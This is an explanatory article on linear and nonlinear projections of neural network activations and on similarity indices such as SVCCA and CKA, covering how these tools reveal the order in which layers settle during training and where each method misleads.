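# Linear and nonlinear projections of neural network representations, and what each shows about training

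## What is being projected, and what would make the picture faithful?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Halfway through the layers, a photograph has become several hundred or several thousand numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own. Researchers who want to know how those numbers become useful often reduce them to two or three per photograph and plot the result, at the start of training and again at later points.

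Linear projection methods, the best known of which is principal component analysis (PCA), compute each coordinate of the plot as a weighted sum of the original numbers. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE instead arrange the points with the aim of preserving some chosen property of the data, often which points are near each other. The two kinds of method lose different information, so the same training run can appear to change abruptly in one plot and hardly at all in another. Which plot to believe depends on what the points represent and what "faithful" means.

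### Layers, activations and checkpoints

When a network processes an input, each of the $D$ units in a layer outputs one number, its activation. The activations for $N$ inputs form a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, in which row $i$ holds the whole layer's response to input $i$ and column $j$ holds unit $j$'s activations across all $N$ inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, uses the same definition.

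A representation describes a layer only through its responses to a chosen set of inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) points out that a complete description of a unit would be a table of its output for every possible input. Nobody could compute such a table, and the paper studies how a unit responds to a specific dataset, such as natural images, rather than to random data.

For image networks, one must also choose what to count as a unit. A convolutional layer applies the same set of detectors, its channels, at every position of the image. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, it computes 65,536 numbers per image. One can treat these as 65,536 units, with each row of the matrix representing an image, or as 64 units, with each row representing one of the image's 1,024 patches. Raghu and colleagues recommend the patch version for comparing the same layer at different times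 in training, and the 65,536-unit version for comparing different layers, because their patches do not correspond.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. Running the same $N$ inputs through $T$ checkpoints gives matrices $X_1,\dots,X_T$ of identical shape, in which row $i$ always corresponds to the same input and column $j$ to the same unit. All the later discussion of how a network changes during training relies on rows and columns matching in this way.

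### Inputs, units or whole networks as points

Most pictures of training plot the rows. Each dot is an input whose original coordinates are its $D$ activations. The usual question is whether dots of different classes move apart during training.

We can also plot the columns of the matrix. Raghu and colleagues treat a unit as the vector of its outputs over the dataset, so each unit is a point in an $N$-dimensional space. Two units are close together in this space if they respond alike across the inputs. This plot uses the same data as a plot of the inputs, but it shows whether units specialise or duplicate each other. A plot of the inputs can show well-separated classes even if half of the layer's units do nothing.

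The remaining option is to let one dot represent a whole checkpoint, so that a training run becomes a path. When the method is PCA, this is called trajectory PCA. The choice of which numbers describe the network matters a great deal. They could be its weights, its outputs on a set of test inputs, or its losses (the sizes of its errors) on those inputs.

In *Projection Path Explorer*, Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (2020) trained 30 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same design and learning rate and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers described every checkpoint both by the 2,500 weights leading into the hidden layer and by the confusion matrix, a 10 × 10 table that counts how often the network gave digit $i$ the label $j$. They then plotted both descriptions with t-SNE. In the plot of the weights, all 30 paths start in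 one cluster, and each quickly moves to its own region. In the plot of the confusion matrices, many paths run together in bundles, especially early in training.

Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so the weight picture is no evidence that the networks learned 30 different solutions. Renumbering the 50 hidden units, along with their connections, changes no output but moves the network to a different point in weight space. There are 50!, or about $3\times10^{64}$, such renumberings. Hinterreiter and colleagues offer these symmetries as the explanation for the separate regions. They also caution that the projection in their confusion picture inflated the distances between the networks' final states. When they started all networks from the same weights and varied only the learning rate, both descriptions gave a similar overall picture, so the choice of description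 can matter in one experiment even if it makes little difference in another.

### Linear projections and PCA

A linear projection multiplies the representation by a matrix with two columns:

$$Y = XW .$$

Row $i$ of $Y$ is the position of input $i$ on the page. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the $D$ activations, with the same weights for every input. In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, Cunningham and Ghahramani (2014) define the whole family as methods that choose a linear map by optimising an objective, such as the separation between labelled classes. They store data points as columns, so they write $Y=PX$. One can instead choose $W$ by hand, for example to plot unit 1 against unit 2.

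Very often the two columns of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The picture is then a view of the cloud of points from one side. Two points can appear closer together than they are, but never farther apart, because dropping coordinates cannot increase distances. This is part of why Cunningham and Ghahramani call orthogonal projections a comfort to people in applied fields, saying that such projections do not artificially create or exaggerate many kinds of structure.

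PCA is the orthogonal projection that keeps the most variance. First subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud is centred on zero. Then choose $W$ to minimise

$$\lVert X - XWW^{\top}\rVert^2 ,$$

the squared error from rebuilding the data out of the picture. By Pythagoras, $\lVert X\rVert^2 = \lVert XW\rVert^2 + \lVert X-XWW^\top\rVert^2$, and the left side does not depend on $W$, so the smallest error and the largest spread on the page are the same goal. The singular value decomposition solves the problem exactly. It writes

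$$X = USV^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge 0$. The first two columns of $V$ are the best $W$, and the positions on the page are the first two columns of $US$. The share of the total variance that survives is the explained variance,

$$\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

PCA dates from the early twentieth century. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report that the oldest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find is from 1960. It shows measurements of 48 turtle shells.

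### Nonlinear embeddings

Nonlinear embeddings such as t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE have no $W$. They adjust the positions of the dots directly until the picture agrees with the data on some chosen property, such as which points are neighbours. de Bodt and colleagues prefer to call these methods "non-parametric", because a nonlinear method can also fit an explicit formula. Moving the dots freely can unroll a curved sheet or separate clusters that overlap from every angle. However, the axes have no meaning, the method doesn't automatically give a position for a new input, and there may be no single answer. Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011) observe in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* that many of these methods can settle in different local optima, so the same method with the same settings can give qualitatively different pictures of the same data.

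### Four inputs and a quarter turn

What counts as a change in a representation? A layer with two units and four inputs is enough to show that the answer depends on the method. Say the centred activations at one checkpoint are

$$A=(2,0),\quad B=(-2,0),\quad C=(0,1),\quad D=(0,-1),$$

and that by the next checkpoint the whole cloud has turned by 90 degrees:

$$A=(0,2),\quad B=(0,-2),\quad C=(-1,0),\quad D=(1,0).$$

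The turn doesn't change the distances between the inputs. $A$ and $B$ are still 4 apart, $C$ and $D$ are still 2 apart, and the other four pairs are still $\sqrt5$ apart. But when projected onto the first unit, the four inputs sit at 2, −2, 0 and 0 before the turn and at 0, 0, −1 and 1 after it. This plot makes it look as if the layer has stopped distinguishing $A$ from $B$ and has learned to distinguish $C$ from $D$.

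The turn need not change any of the network's outputs either. Write it as $X\mapsto XQ$ with $Q^\top Q=I$, and suppose the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $M$. If training has also replaced $M$ with $Q^{\top}M$, the product is the same as before, since $XQQ^{\top}M = XM$.

If we instead leave the cloud where it was and double the activations of unit 2, $C$ and $D$ move to $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$.

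| | Quarter turn | Unit 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection onto unit 1 | changes completely | no change |
| First principal component, refitted | same positions, up to a flip | explained variance falls from 80% to 50%, direction no longer unique |
| Pairwise distances | no change | five of six grow |
| Can the next layer undo it? | yes | yes |

The fixed projection registers the turn and misses the stretch, and the pairwise distances do the reverse.

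Researchers disagree about which of these changes should count. Klabunde and colleagues trace the disagreement through the literature on similarity indices, single numbers such as SVCCA and CKA that express how alike two representations are. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear change, including stretches, because a following linear layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this ignores too much. If a layer has more units than there are inputs, some invertible matrix turns any full-rank representation into any other, so all of them count as equivalent. They also argued that stretching a representation changes how training proceeds, and they considered turns and reflections harmless.

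The fixed projection isn't necessarily wrong in the example. If unit 1 has a meaning of its own, then a rotation that moves $A$ and $B$ off unit 1 is a meaningful change. Klabunde and colleagues describe word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", where treating rotated copies as equivalent makes no sense. And although the next layer *could* undo the rotation, we can check whether it did only by looking at the outputs.

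### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers have often judged such pictures by eye alone. *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Venna, Peltonen and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey of 69 papers on dimensionality reduction from 2000 to 2006, of which 28 (about 40%) used only pictures as evidence of quality. Several numerical scores now exist, and they measure different aspects of quality.

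**Explained variance** applies to linear projections. For centred data and an orthogonal projection, it equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of projected points, divided by the same sum in the original data. Large distances dominate these sums. A value of 80% describes the cloud as a whole, and the distance between any particular pair may still be poorly preserved.

**Stress** compares the distances pair by pair. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the data and $\delta_{ij}$ their distance on the page. The common normalised version is

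$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}(d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2}} .$$

A stress of zero is perfect, but merely enlarging the picture changes the stress, as Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) show in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, they compared a distance-preserving layout, a t-SNE layout and a random scatter of points. By choosing the sizes of the plots, they could produce all six possible rankings of the three, including ones in which the random scatter came first. Published comparisons can go wrong in the same way, because different programs output pictures of very different sizes. The remedy is to multiply every $\delta_{ij}$ by the factor that minimises the stress, $\alpha=\sum d_{ij}\delta_{ij}/\sum\delta_{ij}^2$, and report the stress at that size, which Smelser and colleagues call scale-normalised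 stress.

**Neighbourhood preservation** ignores distances and asks only who is near whom. Let $A_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the data, and $B_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the page. The score is the average overlap,

$$Q(k)=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert A_k(i)\cap B_k(i)\rvert .$$

A random picture scores about $k/(N-1)$, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand points, so a score of 0.3 can be far better than chance. Preserving neighbours is a weaker requirement than low stress. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) treats it as a relaxation of the requirement for small distance errors, but still proves limits on how far it can be achieved in few dimensions. Lueks and colleagues object that a neighbour can slip from rank 1 to rank $k$ without lowering the score, while a slip from rank $k$ to $k+1$ counts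 as a full error. In their example, points on a line swap places in pairs. No rank changes by more than 4, but for every $k$ some point crosses the boundary and the score falls below 1.

**Trustworthiness and continuity** split the errors into two kinds. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) puts the distinction as two questions a user may want to check separately: whether the visible features are real, and whether the data have features that are not visible. Stress mixes the two. So does $Q(k)$, because with $k$ neighbours on both sides every false neighbour on the page takes the place of exactly one true neighbour. The paired scores separate them by asking how far away the intruders came from, and how far away the missing neighbours went. With $r(i,j)$ for the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the data and $\hat r(i,j)$ for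 its rank on the page, Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, define

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\in B_k(i)\setminus A_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr),$$

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\in A_k(i)\setminus B_k(i)}\bigl(\hat r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

$T$ is trustworthiness and $C$ is continuity. The fraction in front scales the sum so that the score is 0 when every neighbour on the page is one of the farthest points in the data. With a thousand points and $k=10$, a neighbour on the page that ranks 11th in the data adds a penalty of 1, and one that ranks 999th adds 989. Random neighbourhoods score about 0.5 in Venna and Kaski's tests, so a trustworthiness of 0.7 is much less impressive than it would be if they scored 0.

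Flattening a globe shows why the two scores trade off against each other. If you cut the globe open and fold it out flat, points that look close together are close on the globe, but places on either side of the cut end up far apart, which reduces continuity. If you squash the globe flat instead, all true neighbours stay together, but the near side lies on top of the far side, which ruins trustworthiness. Venna and colleagues produced both pictures from the same data by changing which error they minimised.

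An orthogonal projection squashes the data, since it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. That fits Venna and Kaski's results on gene-expression data and artificial shapes, where they found PCA a good first choice for continuity and recommended other methods for trustworthiness. They also argued that trustworthiness usually matters more, because viewers act on the closeness they see in the picture. But continuity may matter more to someone asking whether two classes have separated yet, because a tear in the picture looks just like a separation.

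**Consistency over time** comes in when there is a picture for each checkpoint. A point whose activations stood still should stand still on the page, and a point that moved a lot should be seen to move. A single fixed projection gives half of this for free. The displacement on the page is $(x_i^{(t+1)}-x_i^{(t)})W$, and if the columns of $W$ are orthonormal it can never be longer than the real displacement. So all visible motion is real, although some real motion is invisible. Pictures fitted separately to each checkpoint carry no such guarantee, since each may come out turned or mirrored. The usual repair is Procrustes alignment, which picks the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

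$$\lVert Y_{t+1}R-Y_t\rVert^2 .$$

Lin (2022), in *Geometric and Topological Inference for Deep Representations of Complex Networks*, proposes this for following a network's activity over time, to remove the motion of the cloud as a whole so that changes in its shape stand out. In the four-input example, the alignment would erase the quarter turn. Lin grants that a single shared projection has the advantage of treating relationships between moments in the same way as relationships within one moment. However, it may lose distinctions between states that happen to fall on top of each other.

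These goals conflict even in the four-input example. If the projection stays on unit 1 throughout, its explained variance drops from 80% to 20% at the turn. Refitting the projection at each checkpoint keeps the explained variance at 80%, but the axis represents a different direction after the turn.

### Ten classes on a flat page

There is good reason to think that the conflicts are severe for classifiers late in training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) measured the last-layer activations of image classifiers and averaged them within each class. As training went on, these class means, after subtracting their common average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, which puts every pair of classes at the same distance. The activations within each class also contracted around their mean. This pattern, called neural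 collapse, arises under particular conditions, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists among them equally large classes and training that continues after the error has reached zero. Real networks approach the pattern without reaching it, but ten roughly equidistant class means are still a realistic case to plot.

A plane cannot hold ten equidistant points. Three equidistant points form an equilateral triangle. If its sides have length 1, a fourth point at distance 1 from two of the corners must lie on the far side of the edge between them, $\sqrt3$ from the third corner. In general, $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d+1$ equidistant points, so ten points need at least nine dimensions.

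If the ten class means are at the unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$ of ten-dimensional space, every pair is $\sqrt2$ apart. After centring, the means spread over nine dimensions, with equal variance in each by symmetry. A two-dimensional PCA projection therefore keeps 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%. With 100 classes, it would keep 2/99, or about 2%.

A worse problem than the low percentage is that PCA's choice of directions is arbitrary, because all nine singular values are equal. One choice arranges the ten classes as a regular decagon, with adjacent classes 0.28 apart and opposite ones 0.89 apart, although all the true distances are the same. Another choice, using the directions $e_1-e_2$ and $e_3-e_4$ scaled to length 1, puts four classes at the corners of a square and the other six on a single point in the middle. Both pictures keep the same 22% of the variance, but their scale-normalised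 stress is 0.34 for the decagon and 0.61 for the square.

This also hurts consistency. In a real network, small irregularities break the tie between the nine directions, and different irregularities can break it differently at the next checkpoint. If PCA is refitted to each checkpoint, the picture could change from something like the decagon to something like the square even if the class means did not move. Holding the projection fixed prevents that but hides the same 78% of the variance for the whole run.

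Scores based on neighbours give little help with the class means, because each mean is equally far from the other nine and so has no nearest neighbour. They are more useful for individual inputs. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) scatter 100 points around each of the ten unit vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, and use the result as an example where t-SNE succeeds and PCA fails. The centres are 1.41 apart in the full space, but adjacent centres in the decagon are only 0.28 apart, so clouds with a spread of 0.2 overlap heavily. A nonlinear embedding can draw ten separate clusters and score high on trustworthiness. But two dimensions don't have room for ten equally spaced clusters, so some will be closer together than others, and their closeness doesn't show that the classes are similar.

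No map to the plane, linear or nonlinear, can in general avoid false neighbours, which are points that are far apart in the original space but close together in the picture. Li and Mossel consider $n$ points drawn at random from a sphere in a high-dimensional space, with $n$ at most $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. They show that any map of these points into a disc of radius $B$ puts almost every point within little more than $B/\sqrt n$ of another point that was at least 0.2 away on the sphere. Activations are not random points on a sphere, and trained layers tend to use far fewer dimensions than they have units. For example, Raghu and colleagues reduced a layer of 512 units in an image classifier to 25 well-chosen directions and kept nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. Projecting activations is therefore easier than the theorem's worst case, but 25 directions are still many more than two.

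## What do SVCCA and related measures say about the order in which layers settle?

We can check without a plot whether a layer has stopped changing, by computing a similarity index between its whole representation at a checkpoint and its representation at the end of training. Doing this for every layer and checkpoint shows which layers reach their final form early and which reach it late.

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) partly to track when each layer settles during training, and they found that the layers near the input settle first. How much we can conclude from this depends on what SVCCA measures, and later researchers have found serious faults in it.

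### How SVCCA reduces two layers to one number

SVCCA starts from two matrices, $X$ and $Z$, whose rows are the same $N$ inputs and whose columns are units, each centred. The matrices may hold one layer at two checkpoints, two layers of one network, or layers from two networks, and they can have different numbers of units. Each unit is a point in $N$-dimensional space. The weighted sums of a layer's units form a subspace of that space, and SVCCA compares the two subspaces rather than the individual units. The calculation has three steps.

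1. Apply the singular value decomposition to each matrix, as in PCA, and keep the leading directions that together hold 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues regard many of the remaining directions as mostly noise.
2. Look for a weighted sum of the directions kept from $X$ and a weighted sum of those kept from $Z$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the $N$ inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. Then find the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones on its own side, and continue until the smaller set of directions runs out.
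3. Average the $k$ correlations found in this way:

$$\bar\rho=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i .$$

In the second step, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $U_X^{\top}U_Z$, where $U_X$ and $U_Z$ hold the left singular vectors kept in step 1. This expression doesn't include the singular values of $X$ and $Z$, so every direction that passes the 99% cut counts equally, however little variance it has. For the same reason, SVCCA gives a perfect score of 1 to both changes in the earlier four-input example, the quarter turn and the doubled unit.

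SVCCA cuts low-variance directions first because canonical correlation alone can't distinguish useful directions from noise. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer A with 50 directions and two larger layers, B and C, that each contain those 50 plus 150 more. The extra directions are noise in B and useful in C. Canonical correlation gives 50 perfect matches whether A is compared with B or with C. The variance cut can separate the two cases if the noise in B is small.

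Comparing different convolutional layers takes a lot of computation, because the 64-channel layer described earlier then counts as 65,536 units. Raghu and colleagues first apply a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid of values as a sum of waves. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the comparison splits into 1,024 smaller problems with 64 units each. By the paper's rough formula for computation, this takes about 30,000 times less work.

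### The bottom-up pattern in image classifiers

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. (A residual network has shortcut connections that carry the input of each block of layers past the block.) They presented the results as heat maps, the usual output of SVCCA, rather than scatter plots. At several points in training, they drew a grid with the current layers along one side and the layers of the finished network along the other, and coloured each cell by $\bar\rho$. The diagonal cells compare each layer with its own final state, so the diagonals from successive grids form a map of layers against training time. This map can show that a layer is still changing, but not which photographs' representations are changing, because it doesn't plot individual inputs.

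In both networks, similarity to the final state rises first in the layers near the input and later in the layers above them. The very top layers are an exception, possibly because the labels constrain the output directly. Consistent with this, when Raghu and colleagues compared two trained networks that had started from different random weights, the first and last layers were similar and the middle ones differed more.

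Some patterns in the grids reflect the architecture rather than learning. Batch normalisation layers are almost perfectly similar to the layer just before them, because they rescale each unit and canonical correlation ignores rescaling. The residual network's shortcut connections produce stripes in its grids.

We would also expect a bottom-up pattern even if the weights of all layers changed at the same pace, because each layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of every layer below it. A change low in the network alters every representation above it, unless the upper weights happen to compensate. So the heat maps show the order in which representations settle, which may differ from the order in which weights settle.

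Based on the heat maps, Raghu and colleagues propose freeze training, which stops updating the weights of lower layers before those of higher layers. In a ten-layer network, layer 1 stops updating after a tenth of the training time, layer 2 after two tenths, and so on. For the residual network, they froze whole blocks on the same kind of schedule. This avoids computing updates for the frozen layers, and it also improved accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. The later changes to the lower layers were therefore unnecessary, but this doesn't prove that they would have been small, since the upper layers can adapt to whatever features the frozen layers provide.

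In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues used SVCCA to study warmup, the practice of starting with small weight updates and gradually enlarging them. They found that warmup mainly limited change in the deeper layers, and that freezing those layers during the warmup period had a similar effect. They argue that without warmup, the deeper layers make training unstable. This fits the idea that deep layers are still unsettled early in training, although the experiment studied stability and did not test the order in which layers settle.

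The reduction of a 512-unit layer to 25 directions, mentioned earlier, tested whether the network uses the directions that SVCCA picks out. Raghu and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights, ran SVCCA on corresponding layers, and ranked the resulting directions. They then projected one network's activations onto the subspace of the top $k$ directions, without retraining, and measured accuracy. Accuracy rose steeply with $k$ and soon levelled off. When they kept individual units instead, chosen at random or by highest activation, they needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy. In another test, 100 well-chosen units could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, so they conclude that each direction is spread over five or more units on average. SVCCA evidently finds directions that the classifier uses, but the average $\bar\rho$ also includes all the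 other directions that pass the cut.

### Directions that never settle

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end, looking at the individual correlations behind the average. Many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. To test whether these late changes mattered, they took the 100 directions that agreed best between an early checkpoint and the halfway point, and the 100 that agreed worst. The directions that agreed best remained stable for the rest of training, while the others soon lost nearly all correlation with the layer. The researchers interpret the unstable directions as noise that good performance doesn't require.

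An unweighted average gives this noise the same say as the signal, so it tends to understate how much two representations share. Morcos and colleagues therefore weight each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical direction found in $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $x_j$ be the column of activations of unit $j$. The projection-weighted index is

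$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert .$$

The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping $X$ and $Z$ can change the result.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data whose true similarity they knew. Each pair of 200-unit representations shared a signal of 20 to 199 dimensions, with weaker, unrelated noise in the remaining dimensions. As the signal's share shrank, the plain average fell well below the true similarity, the projection-weighted index stayed close to it, and SVCCA's estimate was between the two.

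The researchers then trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time, to predict the next word in two standard collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Lower layers again reached their final representations before higher ones. In a deeper LSTM, the result changed noticeably when the researchers went back to the unweighted average. But cosine and Euclidean distances, which compare the activations directly without canonical correlation, also showed the bottom-up order, though less clearly. The order therefore doesn't depend on how SVCCA selects and averages directions.

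### Centred kernel alignment

A more fundamental objection, mentioned earlier, is that an index should not ignore stretching. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, support this by finding that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions carries information. The effect of stretching on training is clearest in the linear case, where gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most. An index that ignores stretching gives two networks that agree only in their largest components the same score as two that agree only in their smallest.

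Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares pairs of inputs instead of units. For centred $X$, the $N\times N$ table $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every input's activations with every other's, which serves as a measure of how similarly the layer treats the two inputs. $ZZ^{\top}$ is the corresponding table for the other representation. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector, and it simplifies to

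$$\text{CKA}(X,Z)=\frac{\lVert Z^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Z^{\top}Z\rVert},$$

where the norm is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either representation, or enlarging it uniformly, leaves the score at the same value. Stretching a single direction does not: in the four-input example, doubling unit 2 lowers linear CKA from 1 to 0.86.

The kernel version replaces the dot product with a nonlinear measure of closeness. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the tables have the entries

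$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the activations for input $i$. An entry is near 1 if two inputs lie close together relative to $\sigma$, and near 0 if they lie far apart. Let $L$ be the table for the other representation and $H$ the matrix that subtracts row and column means. Then

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}} .$$

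CKA with an RBF kernel is the nonlinear counterpart of linear CKA. A small kernel width $\sigma$ makes only near neighbours count, somewhat as t-SNE and UMAP concentrate on neighbours, while a large $\sigma$ lets the overall layout matter. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

As a sanity check, they also tested whether each index could be used to match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. A match was correct if a layer of one network scored as most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Excluding the output layer left nine candidates, so guessing would be correct about 11% of the time. Accuracy was 99.3% with linear CKA, 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA, and 9.9% with SVCCA, or 15.1% if SVCCA's squared correlations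 were averaged. No other variance threshold made SVCCA accurate. Kernel CKA scored 80.6% with $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8, so it did no better than linear CKA on this test.

This result is strong evidence against using SVCCA to match layers across networks, at least convolutional ones. On the encoders of translation transformers, all the indices did far better than chance. SVCCA scored between about 76% and 91%, depending on where in the layer the researchers took the activations, and linear CKA scored between about 74% and 96%. SVCCA may have done well there because all layers in those transformers have the same width and the data contained more than 75,000 word pieces. The timetable in Raghu and colleagues' paper also involves an easier comparison than the sanity check, because it compares a layer with a later version of itself, and both versions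 come from the same starting weights.

CKA results also suggest why early layers might settle first. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100 develop similar early layers but different late ones. Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA to measure similarity among networks trained on correct labels and among networks trained on shuffled labels. The early layers were equally similar in both groups, but the later layers were more similar among networks trained on correct labels. If early layers learn features that almost any image task needs, they would have to change less as the later layers change.

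### One small direction, two opposite scores

Say a layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances 100 and 2. By the next checkpoint, the first is unchanged, but unrelated noise with variance 2 has replaced the second. We use enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible.

The large direction holds $100/102$, or 98.04%, of the variance. That is just short of 99%, so SVCCA keeps both directions. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. For linear CKA the variances enter squared:

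$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+2^2}=0.9996 .$$

Projection weighting gives a score between them. The weights are proportional to the standard deviations, 10 and $\sqrt2$, so the score is $10/11.41=0.88$. If the noise replaces the large direction instead, SVCCA still gives 0.5, but the other two scores drop sharply.

| Direction replaced by noise | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
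| Variance 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.9996 |
| Variance 100 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |

The SVCCA score can also change abruptly at the 99% threshold. If the small direction had variance 1 instead of 2, the large one would hold 99.01% of the total, SVCCA would drop the small one, and the score would jump from 0.5 to 1. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues apply the 99% rule to the sum of the singular values, not their squares. By that rule, the large direction's share is 10/11, or 91%, so both directions stay and the score remains 0.5. Two programs that both "keep 99%" can therefore give different scores for the same data.

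Whether CKA gives the right answer here depends on what the small direction does. If it is the only one that separates cats from dogs, the network has lost an ability even though CKA has barely changed. If it was noise, the SVCCA score of 0.5 reflects a large change that had no consequences. Neither index uses the network's outputs, so telling these cases apart requires removing the direction and measuring the accuracy, as Raghu and colleagues did with their 25 directions.

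This suggests that CKA can make a layer appear to settle too early in training. Once the few highest-variance directions are in place, the score is close to 1 and hardly changes as the layer learns fine distinctions in low-variance directions. SVCCA makes layers appear to settle too late, because it keeps registering change in directions that never settle.

### What should a score be compared with?

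Randomly initialised networks can score higher on similarity measures than trained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using the activations at the last token of each problem. Linear CKA between pairs of models averaged 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised versions. The overlap of nearest neighbours was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592), so the effect is not specific to CKA. Usama and Chang attribute the high similarity before training to features the architectures share, and conclude that training makes the models less similar.

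Their comparison is between different models, but it also matters for judging when layers settle. A layer whose untrained representation already scores 0.8 against its final state has less to change than a layer that starts at 0.2, so it can appear to settle early just because it started close to its final state. A heat map therefore needs a column for step 0, before any training.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how size alone inflates the scores. For two representations that are nothing but independent noise, CKA is not zero, and it grows with the number of units per input. With standard Gaussian noise and $D$ units in each representation, a direct calculation puts linear CKA at roughly

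$$\frac{D}{N+D},$$

which is 0.5 for a thousand units and a thousand inputs. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but it rarely vanishes. Overlap between lists of $k$ nearest neighbours behaves better, because its chance level, the same $k/(N-1)$ as for neighbourhood preservation, doesn't depend on the number of units. Depth adds another inflation. Researchers often compute the index for every pair of layers in two models and report the highest value, and deeper models offer more pairs from which to draw a lucky maximum.

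Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the rows of one representation to different inputs, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled run must also be scored by its maximum over layers.

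Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the "Platonic" hypothesis that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, raw linear CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They call the claim that these results still support "Aristotelian". It holds that models come to share which inputs are near each other, rather than a global geometry.

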